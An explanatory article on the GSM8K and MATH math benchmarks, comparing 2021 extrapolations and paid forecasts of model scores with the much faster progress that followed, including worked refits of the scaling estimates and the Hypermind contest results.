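# How 2021 forecasts of progress on math word-problem benchmarks fared

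## The two benchmarks and what models scored on them in 2021

GSM8K and MATH are collections of math problems that researchers use to measure how well language models reason. Each is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, so anyone can run a model on it and compare the score with other models' scores. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by continuing the text piece by piece. MATH appeared in March 2021 and GSM8K in October 2021, and no language model of the time did well on either. Researchers and professional forecasters made numerical predictions of slow progress, but scores then rose much faster than they predicted.

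Neither benchmark is hard any more. AI companies were still reporting GSM8K scores for new models in 2024. By the time a language model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, MATH was saturated too, according to a remark that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the top for the results to distinguish them.

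### GSM8K

A team at OpenAI, the company that makes the GPT models, built GSM8K. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, describe about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each takes between 2 and 8 steps of adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, and the team thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. One problem, lightly reworded, will serve as the example from here on:

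> Dean's mother gives him $28 to spend at a toy store. He buys six toy cars at $2 each and five teddy bears at $1 each. His mother then gives him another $10. How much money does he have now?

The cars cost $12 and the bears $5, so Dean spends $17 and has $11 left. The extra $10 brings him to $21. The grade depends only on the final number, so a solution is marked correct if it ends in 21 and wrong otherwise, regardless of its steps.

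Freelance contractors wrote the problems, sometimes starting from seed questions that GPT-3 had generated. Other contractors then solved every problem from scratch, and Cobbe and colleagues fixed or discarded those where the answers differed. In a further check of a smaller subset, answers still differed on 1.7% of problems, so a flawless solver would probably score a little under 100%.

### MATH

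MATH is much harder. It contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, split into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The opening questions of the AMC 8, a contest for middle-school students, are often level 1, and problems from the AIME, an invitational exam for strong high-school students, are level 5.

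In one short example, Tom has one red, one green and one blue marble, plus three identical yellow ones. How many different groups of two can he choose? Two yellows make one group, and two marbles of different colors make six more, since there are six ways to pick two colors out of four. The answer is therefore 7. The arithmetic is trivial, and the hard part is noticing that the yellow marbles are interchangeable, since treating all six marbles as distinct gives 15.

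A program grades answers by exact match. Every reference solution puts its final answer in a box command in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics, and the program compares that answer with the one in the model's box. It ignores some differences in form, so 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same, units are optional, and the factors of a polynomial may come in any order. As with GSM8K, the reasoning is not graded. Hendrycks and colleagues printed one model solution that reached the correct answer, 8, through a derivation that makes no sense.

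For a rough comparison with people, the same team gave 20 randomly chosen test problems to six university students, who had one hour and no calculator. A student who does not like mathematics solved 8 of the 20, or 40%. One who was ambivalent about it solved 13, and two who like it solved 14 and 15. A student with a perfect AMC 10 score and several appearances at the national olympiad solved 18. A three-time gold medalist at the international olympiad also solved 18, missing two because of small arithmetic errors.

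These scores are often useful but easy to overinterpret. All six participants studied computer science; four had co-written the paper, and the other two were friends or acquaintances of its authors. None of them was typical of the general public, or even of students, so the 40%, which is one person's result, is weak evidence of what a typical adult would score. The test also had only 20 problems, and a score of 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Since everyone worked on the same problems, an unusually easy or hard set would have moved all six scores together. The one-hour limit also matters, because it allowed only three minutes per problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% in principle, given enough time. The test does show fairly well that the problems are hard for educated people in a hurry and that mathematical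 training helps a great deal.

### How models attempted the problems in 2021

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of the same dense design. GPT-3 also has smaller versions, so researchers can change the size and keep nearly everything else the same. On Dean's problem, a version with 6 billion parameters answered 11, leaving out the second gift, and the 175-billion version answered 21. Cobbe and colleagues chose their printed samples partly for variety, so these two answers illustrate the effect of size but do not measure it.

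Both of those models had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of one task, in this case the GSM8K training problems with their written solutions. Fine-tuning shifts a model's parameters so that text resembling those solutions becomes more probable. Given Dean's problem, a fine-tuned model writes out the cost of the cars, the cost of the bears, the subtraction and an answer. When the model marks a calculation in the right format, a calculator program fills in the result. The model gets one attempt at the problem.

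Few-shot prompting does not change the model's parameters. The experimenter puts a handful of solved problems into the model's input, adds Dean's problem at the end, and lets the model continue the pattern. The form of the examples strongly influences the form of the output. If each example gives only a question and a final answer, the model will normally produce just a number for Dean's problem too, with no room to work out the $17 first.

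A verifier is a second model, trained to judge whether a proposed solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues built theirs in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a model briefly on the training problems, to serve as a generator of solutions.
2. They had it produce 100 solutions to each training problem, and labeled each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. They trained the verifier on those labeled solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct.

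For a new problem, the generator produces 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. With Dean's problem, some of the 100 will end in 11 and some in the correct answer, 21, and the verifier only has to score one of the correct solutions highest. In the printed samples, the 6-billion-parameter verifier still gave its highest score to a solution ending in 11, while the 175-billion-parameter one gave its highest score to a correct solution. The training labels are also imperfect, since a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct.

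### The starting scores

The scores that these methods produced in 2021 are the baseline for every forecast.

| Benchmark | Model and parameters | Method | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GPT-3, 13 billion | Few-shot prompting | 3.0% |
| MATH | GPT-3, 175 billion | Few-shot prompting | 5.2% |
| MATH | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | Extra math training, then fine-tuning | 5.4% |
| MATH | GPT-3, 13 billion | Fine-tuning | 5.6% |
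| MATH | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Extra math training, then fine-tuning | 6.9% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3, 175 billion | Fine-tuning | 35% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3, 175 billion | Fine-tuning plus a 175-billion verifier | 55% |

The best result on MATH was 6.9%. It came from GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with less than a hundredth of the parameters of the largest GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues had first trained GPT-2 on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises that they collected and generated for the purpose. It solved only about 15% of the level 1 problems and 4% of the level 5 problems.

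The comparison is uneven, though. OpenAI did not then let outside users fine-tune its models above 13 billion parameters, so the 175-billion-parameter model's 5.2% comes from few-shot prompting alone. The prompt held eight problems with their answers but no solutions, because solutions would have taken up too much space. The output was limited to 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the largest model available had to answer a competition problem almost immediately. The 5.2% measures the model's performance in that setup, and how well it could have done in another was an open question.

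The GSM8K figures come from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which lists them as the earlier best results. In its announcement, OpenAI described the verifier system as nearly twice as accurate as fine-tuned GPT-3, which overstates a rise from 35% to 55%. The company also gave some of the problems to a small sample of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60%. It did not say how many children took part, so this comparison deserves at least as much caution as the one with the six students.

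### Getting more out of a trained model

The remaining methods became prominent in the first half of 2022, and none of them changes the model's parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting is few-shot prompting in which the examples include their intermediate steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight such examples by hand and put them before each new problem. A sufficiently large model given such examples tends to answer Dean's problem by first writing that the cars cost $12, that the bears cost $5, and so on. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one.

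Majority voting, which Wang and colleagues call self-consistency, starts from the same prompt but samples many solutions, with some randomness so that they differ, and returns the most common final answer. If the sampled answers are $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where the sum simply counts how many samples ended in $a$. Suppose that of 40 solutions to Dean's problem 14 end in 21, 9 end in 11, and the other 17 are scattered over various other numbers. The vote returns 21, although nearly two thirds of the samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point with a model that is right only 30% of the time: voting still recovers the correct answer as long as the wrong ones are diverse. That condition can fail. Leaving out the second gift always produces 11, and if that were the most common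 slip, the vote would settle on 11 and drawing more samples would only make the error more certain. Unlike a verifier, the method needs no second model and no labeled solutions.

Elicitation means getting a trained model to show more of what it can already do, by prompting or sampling and without retraining it. For example, Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, raised one version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, without changing the model, by adding the words "Let's think step by step" before the answer, with no solved examples. Wei and colleagues concluded that a score under standard prompting is only a lower bound on what a model can do. This makes scores harder to forecast, because they can jump without anyone training a better model.

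### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of a benchmark score is a forecast distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the possible scores. Its median is the score that the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low, and its tails are the small probabilities at either end. The resolution date is the day the true value becomes fixed, so results published later do not count.

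Suppose a forecaster predicts the state of the art on a benchmark next June 30, with a median of 20% and a 5% chance of anything above 40%, and the best score turns out to be 45%. The forecaster was not strictly wrong, having allowed a one in twenty chance of a score above 40%, and one such miss could be bad luck. If it happens on a good share of the forecaster's independent questions, the distributions are too narrow. The size of the miss also matters, because a distribution that gave a score this high one chance in a thousand has failed much more badly than one that gave it one in twenty-five. "State of the art" here means the best score that any eligible system has reported by the date, so it can never go down, and a single successful group is enough to raise it.

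The 2021 forecasts took several forms and did not all predict the same thing. The papers that introduced GSM8K and MATH used log-linear extrapolation, which assumes that accuracy rises by a fixed number of points each time the parameter count grows tenfold. The resulting estimates were about 10^16 parameters for 80% on GSM8K and 10^35 for 40% on MATH. These estimates don't include dates. They also assume that only model size changes, so a new method can make them irrelevant without proving them false.

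Forecasters in a contest on MATH, by contrast, were paid for accuracy and gave probabilities for the state-of-the-art score on particular dates. They had to allow for everything that might raise the score, including larger models, better training data and techniques not yet published. Their forecasts can be graded exactly.

Researchers also stated expectations in ordinary prose, and these are the hardest to check. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that large gains on MATH with practical resources would need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community". They gave no probability or date, and whether they were right depends on whether eight worked examples in a prompt count as an algorithmic advancement.

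## The benchmark authors' extrapolations from model size

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, "assuming a log-linear scaling trend", a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40% on MATH. Cobbe and colleagues made the same assumption for GSM8K and estimated that a model fine-tuned on all 7,500 training problems would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80%. The largest GPT-3 model has 1.75 × 10^11 parameters, so the GSM8K estimate implied a model about 57,000 times as large, and the MATH estimate one about 6 × 10^23 times as large.

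### Rebuilding the MATH estimate

Both estimates come from drawing such a line through the scores of one kind of model at several sizes and finding where it reaches the target. For MATH, the scores come from four versions of GPT-2. All four were trained for one pass over the same math exercises and then on the MATH problems in the same way, so they differ essentially only in size.

| GPT-2 version (parameters) | MATH score | Test problems solved, out of 5,000 |
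|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% | about 270 |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% | about 310 |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% | about 320 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | about 345 |

The main text of the MATH paper prints the estimate without the fit behind it, but the simplest possible fit reproduces it. The line through the smallest and largest models has the slope

$$b = \frac{6.9 - 5.4}{\log_{10}(1.5/0.1)} = \frac{1.5}{1.176} \approx 1.28$$

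percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. To get from 6.9% to 40% a model needs another 33.1 points, which takes about 26 tenfold increases:

$$\log_{10} N = \log_{10}(1.5 \times 10^{9}) + \frac{33.1}{1.275} \approx 9.2 + 26.0 \approx 35.$$

The four models span a little more than one order of magnitude in size, so on a logarithmic scale the line extends beyond the data by about 22 times their width.

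The same paper's GPT-3 results don't fit the line. The fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter version and the prompted 175-billion-parameter version both scored below the largest GPT-2. A line through all six points would slope downward and never reach 40%. Leaving out the GPT-3 results was reasonable, because OpenAI's service did not allow the extra training on math exercises that every GPT-2 model had received. But the estimate therefore used only models at least a hundred times smaller than the largest one available.

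### How far the number moves

Equally defensible choices of points give very different estimates, because a small change in slope greatly changes the required model size. An ordinary least-squares line fitted to all four GPT-2 scores has a slope of 1.22 and reaches 40% at about 10^36 parameters. A line through only the scores of the 0.3- and 1.5-billion-parameter models reaches 40% at about 10^42.

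Sampling error matters even more. The gain from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest is 75 problems out of 5,000. Each score has a standard error of about a third of a point, and the difference between them has a standard error of 0.48. A 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.6 to 2.4 points, which corresponds to model sizes from 10^79 down to 10^25. This calculation treats the two scores as independent. The true interval is likely somewhat narrower, because both models faced the same problems and probably found many of the same ones easy. But the calculation also ignores variation between training runs, which would widen the interval.

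The estimate also assumes a straight line, which can't be right forever because it eventually passes 100%. The usual alternative is an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat close to 0%, steepest at 50%, and nearly flat again close to 100%. On this curve, each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by a constant. That constant is about 1.25 if the curve passes through the same two end points. The odds have to rise ninefold to get from 6.9% to 40%, which takes about 10 tenfold increases instead of 26, so the estimate falls to about 10^19 parameters. The four GPT-2 scores are much too close together, and too close to 0%, to show which shape is better.

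PaLM, a later general-purpose language model that Google trained at three sizes, allows a partial check. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that, with four solved examples in the prompt and no special mathematical training, PaLM scored 1.5% on MATH at 8 billion parameters, 4.4% at 62 billion and 8.8% at 540 billion. Its score rose by about 4.1 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, more than three times GPT-2's rate. At that rate, it would reach 40% at about 10^19 parameters.

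| Way of fitting | Parameters needed for 40% on MATH |
|---|---|
| Line, smallest and largest GPT-2 | 10^35 |
| Least-squares line, all four GPT-2 models | 10^36 |
| Line, GPT-2 at 0.3 and 1.5 billion | 10^42 |
| Line, end points, 95% sampling error | 10^25 to 10^79 |
| Logistic curve, smallest and largest GPT-2 | 10^19 |
| Line, GPT-3 at 13 and 175 billion, prompted | 10^29 |
| Line, PaLM at 8 and 540 billion, prompted | 10^19 |

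The figure "around 10^35" thus suggests much more precision than the data allow. The qualitative conclusion is more reliable, because every fit in the table gives a size that nobody could build. Even a logistic curve combined with the favorable end of the sampling error gives about 10^15 parameters. Extended to PaLM's 540 billion parameters, the original GPT-2 line predicts 10.2%, close to the 8.8% that PaLM scored. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two model families differ in their training and in how they answered. Still, readers who concluded from the MATH paper that size alone would not get a much bigger general-purpose model far were right about the biggest one Google had built a year later.

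### The GSM8K estimate

The GSM8K estimate is better supported. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 3 to 175 billion parameters. The 6-billion model scored 20.6%, and the 175-billion model scored about 33% on their plot. A line through these two scores rises 8.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, more than six times the slope on MATH, and reaches 80% at about 10^16.8 parameters. Later papers give the larger model's score as 34% or 35%, which would lower the estimate to 10^16.3 or 10^15.8. The published estimate of 10^16 is within this range.

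The fitting method affects the result much less than it did for MATH. A logistic curve through 20.6% and 33% gives 10^16 parameters, less than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) below the straight-line estimate. The two fits nearly agree because the scores are already on a nearly straight part of the S-curve and the target lies beyond its steepest point. With only 1,000 test problems, sampling error puts the estimate anywhere from roughly 10^15 to 10^19, which is a wide interval by ordinary standards but very narrow compared with the 54 orders of magnitude for MATH. The extrapolation is also shorter, covering less than four times the range between the two models.

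Cobbe and colleagues also estimated how much training data the 175-billion-parameter model would need. They thought reaching 80% would probably take at least a hundred times as many training problems, or about 750,000. They were less sure of this estimate because accuracy did not follow a straight line as the training set grew. People rarely mention it, but writing 750,000 problems by hand was feasible, though expensive, while building a model with 10^16 parameters was not.

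### When models crossed the thresholds

Models crossed both thresholds in June 2022, fifteen months after MATH appeared and eight months after GSM8K.

The first model to cross the threshold on MATH was Minerva, which Google built by training PaLM further on mathematical and scientific text. With majority voting, the 62-billion-parameter version scored 43.4% and the 540-billion-parameter version 50.3%. Lewkowycz and colleagues listed the 6.9% from 2021 as the previous best published result. They also mentioned another group's earlier test on 90 MATH problems, some of it with reformatted questions, but said it was hard to compare with theirs. That test does not count as an earlier crossing because it covered only selected problems, not the full benchmark.

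The first system to score above 80% on GSM8K appears to be DiVeRSe, which Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) applied to OpenAI's code-davinci-002 in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. DiVeRSe generates 100 solutions to each problem, 20 from each of five prompts, and chooses an answer by a vote weighted by a small verifier's scores. The paper reports 83.2% in its abstract and 82.3% in its results table. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of code-davinci-002, so we can't calculate exactly how far it fell short of the estimated 10^16 parameters. But a model with a trillion parameters, nearly twice the size of PaLM, would still have been 10,000 times smaller than the estimate.

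Later models crossed the same thresholds at far smaller sizes. *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, December 2023) reports that the smallest model to have passed 80% on GSM8K until then had 34 billion parameters, although its table also lists a generator and a verifier of 7 billion parameters each that together scored 84.7%. The paper's own generator and verifier, with 1.3 billion parameters each, reached 81.5%. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 89.2% on GSM8K for a model with about 3.9 billion parameters, without a verifier, and 48.0% on MATH for a 1-billion-parameter model.

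| Threshold | System | Date | Parameters | Score | Gap to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on MATH | Minerva, majority voting | June 2022 | 62 billion | 43.4% | 24 orders of magnitude |
| 40% on MATH | Gemma 3 1B | March 2025 | 1.0 billion | 48.0% | 26 orders of magnitude |
| 80% on GSM8K | DiVeRSe | June 2022 | undisclosed | 82.3% or 83.2% | at least 4, if under a trillion |
| 80% on GSM8K | TinyGSM pair | December 2023 | 2.6 billion in total | 81.5% | 6.6 orders of magnitude |
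| 80% on GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | March 2025 | 3.9 billion | 89.2% | 6.4 orders of magnitude |

Other small models may well have crossed the thresholds with fewer parameters, which would widen the gaps between the extrapolated and actual model sizes. The contrast is greater on MATH, where Gemma 3 1B scored seven times as high as the GPT-2 model that set the 2021 record, despite being smaller.

The small models' scores may be inflated, because text from a public benchmark can leak into training data. Google DeepMind removed known test questions from its training text but acknowledged that a risk remains. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports small models' scores on GSM8K questions and on rewritten versions of them. In one set of runs, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 86.0% to 82.6% and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 87.0% to 79.4%. A drop as large as Phi-3.5-mini's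 would still leave Gemma 3 4B above 80%, and no plausible correction would come close to closing a gap of six orders of magnitude.

### What the small models refute

The crossings refute the conclusion many readers would have drawn from the two estimates, that high scores were a long way off because nobody could build models that big. They do not test the fitted lines, because those lines predict the effect of changing only the number of parameters while keeping the 2021 data, training and way of answering, and Gemma 3 1B differed in nearly everything else.

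The amount of training is the most obvious difference. Google DeepMind trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma on 2 trillion tokens and the 4-billion-parameter one on 4 trillion. Both learned partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to each next token. A further round of training then rewarded correct answers to math problems. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.4% on GSM8K and 24.2% on MATH before that round, and 89.2% and 75.6% after it. Its parameter count stayed the same, but the test conditions changed, so not all of the gain is due to training.

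TinyGSM is a clearer example of gains from better data. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a larger OpenAI model, write 12.3 million grade-school problems with solutions in Python code for about $3,600. That is roughly 1,600 times the number of problems in the GSM8K training set. Fine-tuning on these problems raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding the verifier raised it to 81.5%, above GPT-3.5's own 77.4%. This result is broadly consistent with Cobbe and colleagues' estimate that 80% would take at least a hundred times more data, although they had a far larger model in mind and presumably did not expect another language model to write the problems.

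The small models also depended on large ones. GPT-3.5 generated the data for TinyGSM, and larger teacher models trained the Gemmas. Size still mattered, since the first systems to cross the threshold were among the largest of their time, and these results don't show that someone in 2021 could have trained a 1-billion-parameter model to 48% on MATH just by choosing better text. But a billion parameters are enough to hold the skill, so the problems themselves do not require 10^35 parameters.

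A more direct test of the method would repeat Cobbe and colleagues' experiment with newer models, fine-tuning them on the same 7,500 problems, taking one answer per question, and extrapolating from model size again. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) provide the data for this in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaMA and Llama 2, two families of models from Meta, on the GSM8K training set.

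| Model | Parameters | GSM8K after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 34.0% |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 35.9% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 59.3% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 41.6% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 63.2% |

LLaMA with 7 billion parameters did slightly better than GPT-3, which has 25 times as many. A straight line through the scores of the smallest and largest Llama 2 models rises 21.6 points per tenfold increase in parameters and reaches 80% at about 4 × 10^11 parameters. The same procedure gave 10^16 in 2021, more than 20,000 times as many. The Llama 2 scores rise more slowly toward the top, so 4 × 10^11 is probably somewhat too low, but no reasonable adjustment would raise it to 10^16. The main fault in 2021 was therefore the assumption that GPT-3's slope and starting level would carry over to other models, rather than the use of a straight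 line.

Yuan and colleagues found that a model's pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in its training text, tracks GSM8K scores better than parameter count does. LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B are the same size, but Llama 2 was trained with twice as much computation. Its loss was lower (1.75 against 1.8) and its score was nearly six points higher. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models they compared were trained on different text and split it into tokens differently. The losses are therefore not strictly comparable, so Yuan and colleagues declined to fit a formula to them. Later papers have followed the same idea. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits scores to training computation, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) relates pre-training loss to math results after further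 training.

Model size still matters. Within the Gemma 3 family, MATH scores rise from 48.0% at 1 billion parameters to 89.0% at 27 billion. That is nearly 29 points per tenfold increase, more than 20 times the slope of the GPT-2 line. The larger Gemmas also trained on more text, so size does not explain the whole gain. But the comparison makes it hard to regard 1.28 points per tenfold increase as a property of MATH rather than of GPT-2.

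### The defense that both estimates were conditional

Neither paper predicted that scores would stay low. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote "if trends continue" several times, and Cobbe and colleagues wrote that one can "naively extrapolate" to 10^16 parameters. Both groups used their large estimates to argue for finding something better than increasing model size. Cobbe and colleagues said their evidence "strongly motivates the search for methods with more favorable scaling laws", and Hendrycks and colleagues called for new algorithms. On this view, the estimates worked as intended because they showed that increasing model size alone was impractical, and researchers turned to other methods.

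The defense is strongest for GSM8K, because the same paper introduced a better method. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so Cobbe and colleagues described the verifier as worth about a 30-fold increase in model size. That equivalence applies only to parameter count, since writing 100 solutions with the smaller model and scoring them with another 6-billion-parameter model takes several times as much computation as writing one solution with the larger model. Still, the verifier removed the need to train the larger model.

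The verifier helped the large model more than the small one, so dividing 10^16 parameters by the 30-fold figure, which gives about 3 × 10^14, understates its effect. The 175-billion-parameter model reached 55% with a verifier. If the 6-billion-parameter model reached about 35%, just above the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, then accuracy with a verifier rises by almost 14 percentage points per tenfold increase in size and reaches 80% at about 10^13 parameters. This extrapolation rests on two points, one of them a single run, and is no more reliable than the others. By this estimate, the paper's best method had already lowered the required size by a factor of about a thousand from 10^16, which was the forecast for the method the paper argued against.

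The MATH paper also reported a result that gave reason to doubt its own extrapolation from model size. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% after training on their math exercises, while a GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters scored 5.2% without that training. The paper's main table gives 5.6% for the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers concluded that training on the exercises helped about as much as a 130-fold increase in size. Both papers therefore contained evidence from their own experiments that a single change of method or data could replace one or two tenfold increases in parameters.

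Neither estimate has been refuted, since nobody kept the 2021 recipe and changed only the size. The MATH paper's blunter claim, that "simply using bigger versions of today's Transformers will not solve our task", also looks right given PaLM's score of 8.8%.

Hendrycks and colleagues' view of what would be needed instead is harder to defend. They concluded that strong performance would take "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs". Minerva kept PaLM's architecture, and Lewkowycz and colleagues described a large training dataset as their main novelty. Voting and worked solutions in the prompt were new methods, but simple ones. Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried making GPT-2 write out its steps, which lowered its score. Their call for new ideas was reasonable, but the ideas that worked were more ordinary than "breakthroughs" suggests.

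A forecast that begins "if trends continue" is useful for planning only alongside some view of how likely that is, and neither paper offered one. For MATH, the trend consisted of 75 extra problems solved by four small models, and the paper's own math exercises had just shifted it by the equivalent of a 130-fold increase in size. Even without knowing which method would break the trend, a reader had little reason to expect it to last.

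## What paid forecasters and researchers expected in 2021

The dated, numerical forecasts for MATH come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up in summer 2021. His research group had released MATH a few months earlier. The contest's median forecast for the best MATH score by June 30, 2022 was 12.7%. Google published a score of 50.3% for its Minerva model that day.

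### How the contest worked

Steinhardt presented the contest on August 18, 2021, in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, a post on the blog Bounded Regret. The group had commissioned six questions from Hypermind, a company that runs a forecasting platform. Two were about geopolitics, such as whether American machine-learning experiments would stay larger than Chinese ones. In each of the other four, forecasters predicted the state of the art on one benchmark on June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The contest closed at the end of September and GSM8K came out in October, so no contestant made a forecast about it.

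Participants entered a forecast distribution for each date, and Hypermind combined these into a crowd forecast. A system's score counted only if its developers followed certain rules, such as not training it on the test problems.

Professional forecasters on such platforms typically earn money under a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and it is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. Take someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening and has to report a probability $p$. Under one common rule the penalty is $(p-1)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

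$$0.7\,(1-p)^2 + 0.3\,p^2.$$

This is smallest at $p = 0.7$, the honest answer. Suppose instead that the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The expected penalty becomes $0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$, which is smallest at $p = 1$, so the same person would do best by claiming to be certain. Only the first rule is proper. For forecasts of a score rather than a yes-or-no event, a common proper rule is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster gave to the true value. This rule heavily penalizes forecasters who gave the true value a density close to zero.

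The contest fell slightly short of this ideal because each question had a fixed prize pool of $5,000 for its four dates. One participant's gain was another's loss, so everyone had a reason to keep good arguments private. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part and published his predictions and reasoning, complained that the question pages contained very little discussion.

The forecasters also had little money at stake. Between 60 and 70 people forecast each benchmark, so the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per date. Later dates paid more, with $3,000 of the $30,000 total going to 2022 and $12,000 to 2025. If the six questions shared the 2022 money equally, a typical participant earned about $8 for forecasting the 2022 MATH score.

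### The MATH forecasts and the outcomes

| Resolution date | Median forecast in 2021 | State of the art | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points |
| June 30, 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 48.6 points |
| June 30, 2024 | 31% | between 69.6% and 94.8% | at least 38.6 points |
| June 30, 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least 42.8 points |

The 2023 value is the score of a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematics. The last two rows give bounds. The 69.6% from 2023 is a minimum for June 2024. The 94.8% comes from *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a separate question on the public forecasting site Metaculus about the record by the start of 2025. It is a maximum for the 2024 value and a minimum for the 2025 value, provided that the Hypermind contest would have accepted the same results. The conclusion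 doesn't depend much on that assumption. *HARP* (2024), which introduced a harder set of competition problems, collected the MATH scores that developers had reported by December 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was at 86.5%, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model from Anthropic, was at 69.2%, well above the crowd's median for June 2025.

Barnett's question opened on December 13, 2021, a few months after the contest, and 76 people eventually forecast on it. When it closed on January 1, 2025, the crowd's median was 95.1%, and half of its probability lay between 92.9% and 97.2%, according to Metaculus. The result was almost exactly in the middle of that range. But participants could revise their forecasts until the question closed, so the accuracy of the closing forecast is almost no evidence of what they expected in December 2021. The Hypermind forecasts are more informative about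 2021 because the contest closed when the best score was still 6.9%.

The crowd's median was far too low, and its distribution was too narrow to allow for such a large error. The result lay far out in the upper tail, outside the crowd's 90% credible interval, the range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. According to a 2023 review of the contest on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the crowd considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

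A rough calculation shows the size of the error. If "extremely unlikely" meant a 5% chance, which is a generous reading, a bell curve with a median of 12.7% and 5% of its probability above 20% would have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. A score of 50.3% is more than eight standard deviations above that median, which makes it effectively impossible under this curve. A bell curve may be the wrong shape, since benchmark scores can jump upward but a record can't fall. A lognormal curve fitted the same way has a longer upper tail, but it still gives a score of 50.3% or more a chance of only about one in three million. The crowd's actual distribution matched neither curve exactly, so these figures only indicate the scale of the error. Still, someone who knew nothing about AI and spread their probability evenly from 0% to 100% would have scored much better for 2022 than either curve.

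The shape of the distribution probably matters more here than the median, because the state of the art stays flat until a group publishes something better, and then it jumps. A sensible forecaster looking one year ahead, without foreseeing Minerva, might have given an 80% chance to ordinary progress, with a final score between 7% and 17%, and a 20% chance to a serious attempt by a well-funded group, with a final score between 15% and 65%. This forecast has a median of about 13%, nearly the same as the crowd's, but it gives about a 6% chance of a score above 50%.

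For 2025, the crowd's range was roughly 40% to 60%. Steinhardt warned at the time that limits in Hypermind's software might have made the range too narrow. At least six months before the forecast date, the record was already nearly 35 points above the top of that range.

### The other three benchmarks

MATH was by far the worst of the four misses for 2022, and on one benchmark the crowd expected too much.

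| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Classifying images that an attacker has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

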